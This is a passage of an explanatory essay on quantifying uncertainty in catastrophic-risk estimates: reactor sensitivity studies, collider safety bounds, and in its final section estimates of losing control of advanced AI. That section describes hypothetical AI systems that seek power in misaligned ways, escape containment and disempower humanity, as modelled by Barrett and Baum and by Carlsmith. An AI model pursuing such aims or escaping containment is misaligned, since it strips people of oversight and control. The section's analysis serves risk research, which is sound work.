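To calculate it, the analyst fixes X at some value, averages Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance, is the share that X explains by itself. The total-effect index adds every interaction that involves X:

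T = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) / Var(Y)

If the pumps' uncertainties are independent, each pump has a first-order index of 12%, and the valve, with its EF of 3, has an index of 0.04%. The interaction between the pumps accounts for the remaining 75% or so of the variance, so each pump's total-effect index is 88%. The valve accounts for half the risk calculated from medians and 15% of the risk calculated from means, but almost none of the variance.

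The shares also depend on the scale. On a log scale the valve's share rises from 0.04% to about 9%, because taking logs reduces the influence of extreme draws. The product of three inputs changes even more. Its log is a sum with no interactions, so the shares in the table add up to 100%. On the ordinary scale the widest input explains only 9% of the variance by itself, the other two together explain less than 1%, and interactions account for the remaining 90%. Logs are better when an analyst wants to know the order of magnitude, while the ordinary scale is better for finding which rare combinations of high values produce most of the variance.

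Variance-based indices usually need many runs. A standard method for ten inputs with 10,000 draws takes 120,000 runs. A small fault tree can be run that many times quickly, but a detailed simulation of a melting core would need a great deal of computing time. In their basic form, the indices also assume that the inputs are independent. If both pumps' estimates come from the same data, the analyst should treat them as one input.

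### Two models of earthquakes

All these measures take the model's structure as given. To find out whether a structural assumption matters, an analyst has to replace it and rerun the model. The 1990 study did this for earthquakes, using two sets of curves for how often shaking of a given strength would reach each site. One set came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the other from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body. Each group had asked experts to interpret the available data. The NRC considered the two sets equally valid.

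The analyses using the Livermore and EPRI seismic hazard curves were otherwise identical, including the fault trees and failure rates. At Surry, the mean core-damage frequency from earthquakes was 120 per million years with the Livermore curves and 25 with EPRI's. At Peach Bottom, the figures were 77 and 3.1, a factor of 25. According to the NRC, the gap arose because Livermore allowed for much more uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance, while EPRI divided the region into finer seismic zones and included very little of that uncertainty.

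The choice of curves also changes which hazard contributes most. Earthquakes account for about 70% of Surry's total mean frequency with the Livermore curves but only a third with EPRI's, where internal causes contribute most. The Livermore mean is also higher than EPRI's 95th percentile, so the range calculated from the EPRI curves alone would have given an analyst little sign that an equally respectable model produced such a high estimate.

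Bohn, Wheeler and Parry (1988), in *Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, recommend sampling alternative models along with the other inputs, using expert opinion to assign each model a probability. Weighting the two models equally would give Surry a mean of about 73 per million years from earthquakes. A single distribution is convenient and includes both models, but a reader who saw only the combined result would not learn that the ranking of hazards depended on one disputed choice. Reporting the two results separately, as the NRC did, seems better when there are only two models and no good basis for weighting them.

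### Scenarios that nobody has modelled

Sensitivity analysis can test only the inputs and structures in a model, so it cannot show how much risk an omitted scenario would add. As Sandia National Laboratories points out, the 1990 study analysed earthquakes and fires in detail at two plants, unlike the 1975 study. At Surry this raised the mean core-damage frequency from 40 per million years to 76 with the EPRI curves, or 171 with Livermore's. An analyst could have varied the inputs for every generator and valve in a model of internal causes without discovering that earthquakes and fires together added about as much to the frequency as all the internal causes, or more.

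The 1990 study covered only accidents that begin at full power. Jo, Lin and colleagues (1995) later examined other operating conditions at Surry in *Evaluation of Potential Severe Accidents During Low Power and Shutdown Operations*. In the steam generators, where reactor water heats a separate supply of water, the 1990 analysts considered the rupture of one tube but not several at once, although the NRC acknowledges that several might rupture. They also screened out aircraft crashes, hurricanes, tornadoes and floods at Surry because the estimated frequencies were low. That may well have been right for the site, but later sensitivity tests can't reveal an error in a screening estimate, because a scenario left out of the model has no inputs to vary.

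The NRC warns that core-damage frequencies below 10 per million years need caution, partly because of events that nobody considered. Peach Bottom's mean from internal causes was 4.5 per million years, so the warning applies to one of the study's main results. A missing scenario with a frequency of 4.5 per million years would double that figure. An analyst can calculate how large an omission would have to be to matter, but needs engineers, inspectors and accident records to determine whether such a scenario exists.

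Even with this limit, sensitivity analysis helps people decide where to spend money on evidence. Bohn and colleagues argue that it should identify the uncertainties that prevent a useful comparison, because narrowing them can improve a decision even if the best estimates stay the same. If Surry's owner had to show that the plant's total mean core-damage frequency was below 100 per million years, the plant would pass with the EPRI curves, which give 76, and fail with Livermore's, which give 171. Better evidence about how earthquakes shake the site might therefore settle the matter. Perfect information about diesel generator 1 probably would not, because making it start every time would remove only about 10 per million years from the part of the frequency due to internal causes.

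## Particle collider reviews and what an upper bound requires

Reactor analysts can estimate risk from records of past pump and valve failures. In 1999, people began to worry that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. Physicists had no comparable records for the feared disasters, which involved things nobody had ever observed, so they tried to show that the probability must lie below some limit instead of estimating it.

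The collider was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which smashed gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) names black holes and "strangelets" as the two leading fears. Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter rich in strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary atoms. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter. A third fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

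Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review these scenarios. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues conclude in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physics rules them all out. Strangelets would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable, very small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, a collision could make one, and the lump's charge were negative. They thought each of these conditions unlikely.

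### The cosmic-ray argument

The physicists also had an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, and they have been striking the Moon, the stars and each other for billions of years. If collisions like RHIC's were dangerous, some of these natural collisions should have caused visible damage.

Jaffe and colleagues estimate that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on the Moon's surface at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. Most strangelets made there would be moving fast and would break up before they stopped, so the physicists divide by a million, leaving 10²². RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Because the Moon has survived, they put the chance of a disaster at RHIC below 2 × 10¹¹ / 10²², or 2 in 100 billion.

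The limit depends on which lunar collisions count as similar to RHIC's ("gold" here includes other very heavy nuclei):

| Collisions counted | Number after allowing for break-up | Limit for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1, which is no limit at all |

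Jaffe and colleagues take the first row very seriously because they expect strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and consider iron heavy enough. They may well be right, but this means the strongest limit depends on theory as well as on the Moon's survival.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, consider a worse case. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. If collisions make only strangelets that are slow relative to the collision's center of mass, those made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would move at close to the speed of light and shatter, so the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC is safe. They therefore count the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these would end up in newly forming stars and eventually make them explode, and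 astronomers see too few supernovae for that to happen often. This gives an upper limit on the risk of 2 in 100 million over ten years.

The supernova limit also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second could do harm at RHIC, but one made in space would have to last millions of years to reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues concede that under worst-case assumptions there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They regard those assumptions as contrived, and note that a gap in the cosmic-ray argument doesn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely.

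The reviewers' rough model of strangelet production gives about one dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. The model divides the probability by 50 for each added nuclear particle and by 5 for each added unit of strangeness, about 40 factors in all. If every factor were half as large, the estimate would be about a trillion times higher and still negligible. The more important uncertainty is whether strangelets would form in this way at all.

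### How low is low enough

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) argues that the published limits were much less reassuring than they looked. A 2-in-100-million chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The 1-in-100,000 limit amounts to 60,000 expected deaths. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that an even weaker limit, about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". The phrase was removed after Kent objected.

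Dar and colleagues also claimed that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk equals their limit of 2 in a billion per year, the expected number of disasters over that time is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%.

Kent says that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The true risk could be zero, and on current theory it is. The 120 deaths reflect how weak the bound is and are not a forecast. British rules on radioactive waste allowed a yearly risk of at most one in a million of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The bound from the supernova argument is about two million times higher.

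*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes another flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival is, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The limit for the decay of empty space has the same problem, because nobody could observe a universe after the decay had reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and still got a limit of one in a trillion per year.

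### The Large Hadron Collider

The reviewers of RHIC had dismissed the possibility of black holes because they assumed gravity was far too weak at that scale. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that later work in string theory undermined this assumption. In some theories with extra dimensions, gravity becomes strong at very short distances, so the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN might make microscopic black holes.

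*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) again starts from cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have hit the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answer this in layers:

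1. Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost instantly.
2. If they don't, most should carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, with no visible harm.
3. If they are somehow both stable and neutral, their growth depends on the distance at which gravity starts to behave abnormally. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the solar system's lifetime to grow dangerous. Above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

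The two ranges in the last step overlap, so every case falls into at least one of them. Giddings and Mangano also assume the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in dense stars. This is a much better argument than a single count of collisions, because each layer covers the case where the previous one fails.

The case on strangelets relies more on theory. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for the LHC, which limits the risk to only about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. Ellis and colleagues instead use measurements from RHIC, which fit a simple model of particles emerging from a very hot furnace. In this model, a strangelet is as unlikely to emerge from the collisions as an ice cube is from a furnace, and even less likely at the LHC than at RHIC.

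A more energetic collider needs a new comparison with nature. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeats the black-hole analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano's paper concludes that there is no significant risk but does not state a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, and argues that such an estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

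Ord and colleagues turn this objection into a formula. A safety analysis gives the probability of harm if its argument is sound, but a decision-maker needs the total probability:

P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm if flawed)

Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is flawed. The total chance of disaster is 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the case where the argument is flawed. If a better model cut the one-in-a-million estimate to one in a trillion, the total would only fall to about 10 in a million.

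The two inputs in the second term are hard to justify. To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues look at how often experts make mistakes. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also count about 30 steps in the supernova argument, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that at least one is wrong. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

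These rates are only loosely relevant, because many errors leave a paper's conclusion intact. An analyst who counts every error as a flaw must also estimate the chance of harm given a flaw from all errors, not only the disastrous ones, which makes that chance correspondingly low.

The chance of harm if the safety argument is flawed should be whatever a reasonable person would believe without that argument. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000. The chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%, which they think nobody should assume without a substantive argument. This judgment seems a little harsh for strangelets, since the four conditions for danger provide a substantive argument, though it could also be flawed.

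Both inputs are guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough expert judgements when a choice is unavoidable, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is right, but multiplying guesses doesn't make them precise. If the chance of a flaw is anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the chance of harm given a flaw is from 0.1% to 10%, the total in the example runs from 1.1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The formula is much better for showing that a very small number is unjustified than for finding the right one.

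Another objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is close to zero, the true risk can be only slightly lower but much higher.

### No failures in n trials

Some upper limits need fewer guesses because they come from counting trials without a failure. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. Showing that p is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, or three million years if p is a yearly risk.

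In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that the collider limits allow one expected disaster over the Moon's lifetime, in which case the Moon still had a 37% chance of surviving. At 95% confidence, the limits would be about three times higher.

The rule works without a model of how the failure happens, but the trials must be independent, have the same probability of failure, and resemble the case in question. Cosmic rays provide an enormous number of trials, but the lunar table shows that this number falls quickly as the required resemblance becomes stricter. Someone must also be able to observe a failure, so we can't simply count the years in which humanity survived as successful trials.

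### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. If each of the three layers of the LHC safety argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a million. But the same few physicists might make related mistakes in all three.

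If nothing is known about how several events depend on each other, the probability that they all occur can be as high as the smallest of their individual probabilities. It can't be higher, because the events can't all occur more often than the rarest one does. *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025) traces limits of this kind to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1940.

Suppose four barriers fail with probabilities of 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%:

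| | If independent | With unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|
| All four fail | 1 in a million | 0 to 1% |
| At least one fails | 17% | 10% to 18% |

Independence changes the upper limit in the first row by a factor of 10,000 but hardly matters for the second. The upper limit on the probability of at least one failure is the sum of the individual probabilities.

Dependence can also make a disaster less likely. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating. Ellis and colleagues explain that both processes rely on very similar quantum principles, so if black holes didn't evaporate, they probably wouldn't lose their charge either.

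### Probability boxes

An analyst can apply the same caution to a whole distribution by using a probability box, or p-box. The analyst draws an upper and a lower curve for the probability that a quantity lies below each value, and claims only that the true curve lies between them.

Suppose an expert will say only that a pump's failure probability has a lognormal distribution, with a median between 0.003 and 0.03 and an EF between 3 and 10. The 95th percentile could then be anywhere from 0.009 to 0.3, and the chance that the failure probability is below 0.01 could be from 5% to 96%.

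To carry p-boxes through a model, the analyst cuts each input into slices of known probability, each with a lowest and highest value, and works out the lowest and highest result for every combination of slices. If the dependence between the inputs is unknown, the probabilities of the combinations are unknown too. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) therefore searches over every set of combination probabilities that is consistent with the known probability of each slice.

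The range of possible results can be wide even when the input distributions are specified exactly. In the earlier two-pump example, each pump has a median failure probability of 0.01 and an EF of 10. The 95th percentile for the probability that both fail is 0.0026 if the analyst's uncertainties about the two pumps are independent and 0.01 if they are fully correlated. If the dependence is unknown, the 95th percentile can be anywhere from about 0.00008 to 0.024. It can exceed the fully correlated value because full correlation pairs the highest values with each other, which only raises results that are already high.

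P-boxes are wide because the analyst doesn't assume that errors cancel without a reason to. They can also be wider than necessary if an input appears twice. If p lies between 0.2 and 0.6, then p × (1 − p) lies between 0.16 and 0.25, but treating the two factors as separate gives 0.08 to 0.48. Careful algebra can remove that extra width, but any other narrowing takes new evidence or another assumption. A wide box can still settle a decision if all of it lies on one side of the acceptable limit.

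### A percentile is not a bound

The model and its inputs must be right for the 95th percentile from a Monte Carlo calculation to mean that the risk is almost certainly no higher than that value.

Suppose each failure probability in the four-barrier example has an EF of 3, with the earlier figures as medians. If the failures and the uncertainties are all independent, the chance that all four barriers fail has a median of one in a million and a 95th percentile of 9 in a million. But if the barriers share a common cause of failure, the true chance could be 1 in 100 even with every input exactly at its median. That is about 1,100 times the 95th percentile, and running more Monte Carlo draws from the model that assumes independence would not reveal it.

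An upper bound is a value that the true probability can't exceed if certain stated conditions hold. The conditions can fail too, so a bound that allows for this has to include the chance that they do:

P(harm) ≤ limit if the conditions hold + P(the conditions fail)

This bound assumes that harm is certain if the argument is flawed, so it needs no estimate of the chance of harm given a flaw. But it can be much higher than the original estimate. If each of the 30 steps in the supernova argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is at most 0.3%, however the errors depend on one another, and the bound rises from 2 in 100 million to about 0.3%. To keep it below one in a million, the physicists would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that all 30 steps are right. Hardly anyone thinks the real risk was close to 0.3%, because dangerous strangelets seem very unlikely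 on other grounds, but that is a judgement about physics that the count of supernovae can't replace.

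## Estimates of losing control of advanced AI

The collider reviewers could compare their machines with cosmic rays, but no natural comparison exists for a loss of control of advanced AI, in which AI systems would pursue aims their makers never intended and nobody would be able to correct or stop them. Most of the numerical estimates use the reactor analysts' approach of combining estimates for smaller events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes both fault trees and event trees in its account of the field.

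### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of disaster, in which a superintelligence takes control from humanity and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. By a superintelligence they mean an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects. Their tree needs six conditions to hold together:

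1. An AI can, in principle, improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence.
2. People build a "seed" AI capable of starting that process.
3. Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Most of these conditions have further branches. The seed AI might have a new design, copy a whole human brain, or be something else. Its goals might be unsafe because nobody tried to make them safe, the theory was wrong, the programmers made a mistake, an adversary interfered, or for some other reason. Barrett and Baum repeat these five reasons for each of three approaches to making the goals safe, both before and during the AI's self-improvement, which makes 30 basic events under condition 4 alone. The many "other" branches serve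 the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's category for unlisted accidents.

Barrett and Baum left out the probabilities because many were highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They thought the tree could still help people communicate, choose early warning signs to watch for, and see where an intervention such as a review board might reduce the risk.

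They were also unsure whether some disasters needed every safety measure to fail or only one. In those cases they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. This is more honest than picking one, but the choice can greatly change the estimate. If two measures each fail half the time, independently, the chance that both fail is 25% and the chance that at least one fails is 75%. If each fails 1% of the time, the chances are 0.01% and about 2%, which differ by a factor of about 200.

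Even the gates they settled on can be unclear. They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but the next sentence says that both must fail. Requiring both makes more sense, because an AI that never becomes superintelligent can't escape as a superintelligence. Anyone who later put numbers into the tree would first have to notice the discrepancy.

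### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) does give numbers. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and understand their own strategic situation. The catastrophe happens by 2070 if all six of these premises are true:

| Premise, given that those above it are true | Probability |
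|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and do enormous damage (over $1 trillion) | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
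| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his premises is 5.1%. He later raised his estimate to about 10%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, notes that Carlsmith doesn't seem to have published which premises had changed. Raising the two 40% premises to 57% would alone be enough to double the product.

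Each probability is conditional on the premises before it, so the multiplication doesn't assume that the events are independent. If systems that are hard to align are also more likely to do damage, the probability of premise 4 should already reflect that. But people have to do the conditioning in their heads, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, reports that workshop participants struggled with this. Premise 3 can be true in a world that also contains some well-aligned systems, which might help defend against the others. To estimate premise 4, a person has to average over worlds with such systems, worlds with early warnings, and worlds where a dangerous system appears suddenly.

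In fault-tree terms, Carlsmith's six premises form a single cut set, so his figure covers one broad scenario. Other routes to losing control would add to the total, by an amount that depends on how broadly people read the premises.

### Ranges for probabilities near a half

A reactor analyst would give each premise an error factor. If premise 1 has a median of 65% and an error factor of 3, the 95th percentile for the probability that APS systems become feasible is 195%, and about a quarter of the draws from the lognormal distribution would exceed 100%.

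These impossible values above 100% also inflate the mean. If each of the six premises had an independent lognormal distribution with Carlsmith's figure as its median and an error factor of 3, the mean of the product would be about 20%, nearly four times his estimate. Lognormals suit small probabilities, such as that of a pump failing, but Carlsmith's range from 40% to 95%.

One remedy is to apply the error factor to the odds rather than the probability. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 65% corresponds to odds of 1.86. Any positive odds convert back to a probability between 0 and 1. If the odds are uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, they run from 0.62 to 5.6, and the probability runs from 38% to 85%. When the logarithm of the odds follows a normal distribution, the probability follows a logit-normal distribution. Using this distribution for all six premises, with the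 same factor of 3, gives a mean product of about 5.0%, almost the same as Carlsmith's own figure.

The two methods give nearly the same results for small probabilities, because odds of 1 in 1,000 are almost identical to a probability of 1 in 1,000. An analyst can therefore use log-odds throughout a model that contains both rare and likely failures.

A beta distribution with parameters 6.5 and 3.5 would also work. Its mean is 65% and its 90% range is about 40% to 87%, close to the range from the log-odds. For a diesel generator, those parameters would represent 6.5 successes in 10 trials. There are no such trials for whether APS systems become feasible by 2070, so here the parameters only express how confident someone feels.

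### The model in Analytica

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses logit-normal distributions for the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises. Its model runs in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating influence diagrams. Users can enter their own probabilities or those of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They can also combine the result with broader arguments, such as one based on how often past predictions of catastrophe have been right.

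The reviewers disagreed widely, and the median of their own overall estimates was 9.15%. The model treats the answers to each of the six questions as a sample from a wider distribution, fits a logit-normal curve to them, and multiplies draws from the six curves. The article describes the result as the variation across expert opinion, with a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%.

That can't describe these experts well, since half of them put the probability above 9%. The model draws the estimate for each premise separately, so a simulated expert can combine one reviewer's optimism about alignment with another's optimism about containing the damage, even if no real reviewer held both views. The shape of the fitted curves may also explain some of the gap. The article acknowledges that the six estimates are probably correlated and that the model leaves this out.

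Starting with Carlsmith's own figures and widening all six distributions together lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%. Someone who looked only at the median might mistakenly conclude that greater uncertainty about AI makes it safer.

### A survey and 5,000 simulated forecasts

Froolow had already reached a similar conclusion. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* was an entry in a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented, and had said that an estimate of 3% would change its plans.

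Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. Froolow based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that human-level AI would be invented, and separated the risk of an AI escaping control from the risk of somebody deliberately using one to cause a catastrophe.

To combine the answers, Froolow borrowed a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The method is to pick one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, then multiply them. Repeating this produced 5,000 synthetic forecasts. The risk was below 3% in about half of them and 50% or more in about 5%. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%.

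When several probabilities are multiplied together, one very low answer can lower the product much more than any high answer can raise it. Suppose the usual answer to each question is 60%. A respondent who answers 6% to one question divides the product by ten, but even an answer of 100% multiplies it by only 1.7. With six questions, there are six chances for a very low answer. Froolow concluded that people in the field had been overestimating the risk because they expected high and low errors to cancel.

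The shape of the results stayed similar under several checks. When Froolow used only the answers of self-described experts, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of the forecasts were still below 3%. Merging some of the premises, in case Carlsmith had divided the argument too finely, made very low forecasts somewhat less common but barely changed the headline figure.

### Does uncertainty lower the risk?

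A small example separates the median from the mean. Suppose each of six premises has a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chance, and knowing one tells you nothing about the others. The average for each premise is 0.5. The product depends only on how many premises have the higher value:

| Premises at 0.8 | Chance of this | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.006% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.10% |
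| 3 | 31% | 0.41% |
| 4 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 9% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 2% | 26% |

The median product is 0.4% and the mean is 1.6%. Without uncertainty, six premises at 0.5 would give 1.6% for both, so uncertainty has cut the median by three-quarters and left the mean unchanged. (The mean matches Froolow's headline figure by coincidence.) About two-thirds of the mean comes from the 11% of cases in which at least five premises are high.

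If the probabilities of the six premises move together, so that all are 0.2 or all are 0.8, the product is either 0.006% or 26%, and the mean is 13%, more than eight times as high as before. The same state-of-knowledge correlation raised the estimate for two pumps of the same model, but its effect is larger here because there are six factors instead of two.

Some correlation of this kind seems likely. If alignment turns out to be harder than expected, more systems will probably misbehave and stopping them will probably be harder. Some pairs of premises could instead be negatively correlated. Froolow gives the example of AI developed by copying human brains, which might make the invention of AI more likely but alignment easier. A high value for one premise would then go with a low value for another, and the mean would fall.

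The mean is the right number for someone who needs a single probability, for the same reason as with Kaplan and Garrick's coin. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 33%, the chance of catastrophe is 17%.

The Analytica article makes the same point and explains why Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's method was legitimate for their question. They asked why astronomers see no alien civilisations when a standard formula for the number of civilisations suggests that our galaxy should contain many. If ten billion civilisations and none are equally likely, the average is five billion, but seeing none is no surprise. They needed the probability that the number is below one, and uncertainty does raise that probability. The chance of catastrophe is instead an average over the uncertainty, so widening the distribution doesn't lower it by itself.

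The mean in the Analytica model falls slightly as the uncertainty grows. The model holds each premise's median fixed, and widening a logit-normal distribution pulls its mean towards 50%, which lowers the mean for the four of Carlsmith's six premises with figures above 50%. If the odds for every premise were uncertain by a factor of 27 either way, the mean product would fall from 5.1% to about 4%. With infinite uncertainty, each premise would be equally likely to be impossible or certain, and the mean product would be 1 in 64. If an analyst instead holds the means fixed and keeps the premises independent, the mean product does not fall.

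The effect of uncertainty on the median also depends on whether the argument multiplies the probabilities of steps toward catastrophe or of steps toward avoiding it. Suppose that catastrophe will happen unless people solve six separate problems, each of which they will solve with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. Uncertainty then seems to make the world more dangerous. The median chance of solving all six is 0.4%, so the median risk of catastrophe is 99.6%, compared with 98.4% if every probability were 0.5.

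Restating Carlsmith's premises as negatives would not cause this reversal, although *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests that it would. "Alignment is not hard" with a probability of 60% is the same claim as "alignment is hard" with a probability of 40%, and a logit-normal distribution gives the same results for both. The reversal occurs only in a different model of the world, in which safety requires six successes.

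People in the field disagree about which kind of model is closer to the truth. According to the article, Nate Soares argues that many actors will be able to build dangerous AI, so a lot has to go right to prevent a disaster. Holden Karnofsky thinks humanity might muddle through without a complete plan, as it has with earlier threats. Treating the uncertainty in Carlsmith's six numbers more carefully can't settle this disagreement.

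### The critics and Froolow's reply

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, pressed Froolow on the headline figure. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which means that Froolow converted the 5,000 forecasts to odds, averaged their logarithms, and converted back. In the discussion Froolow worked out several other ways of combining the same answers:

| How the answers are combined | Risk of catastrophe |
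|---|---|
| Respondents' direct answers to the overall question, averaged | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiplied | 18.7% |
| Ordinary average for each question, then multiplied | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's six answers multiplied, then the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| 5,000 random mixtures of answers, then the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which Froolow presents as the effect of taking uncertainty seriously, comes from two choices about how to summarize the answers. The ordinary average of the 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%, almost exactly the product of the ordinary averages for each question, as it has to be when the draws are independent. The fall from 18.7% to 9.65% therefore comes from averaging each question differently, and the rest comes from the summary chosen for the final forecasts. Neither choice shows that catastrophe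 is less likely than the respondents' average answers imply.

One critic gave a quicker way to show that 1.6% is too low as an overall probability. In about 7.6% of the forecasts, the risk is above 35%, so even if it were zero in all the others, the overall chance of catastrophe would be at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%.

Another critic described a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. Your overall chance is therefore 25%, so you gain $5 on average and should take the bet. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only about 9%, which would lead you to refuse it. The same critic thought geometric means were reasonable for pooling several people's forecasts of one question. But once someone has decided what to believe about each possible world, they should use the ordinary average to decide how to bet.

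The headline figure also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Froolow removed the most extreme 10% of answers to each question, the figure rose to around 7%. Only one question, about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, still had answers that varied by more than a factor of ten.

Froolow admitted in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and the survey answers show some correlation. Five respondents gave one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. If those 19 low answers had been distributed at random, the expected number of respondents with three or more would be about 0.3, but the actual number was three. Froolow acknowledged the clustering but didn't think it was strong enough to change the conclusion that low-risk worlds are more likely than high-risk ones.

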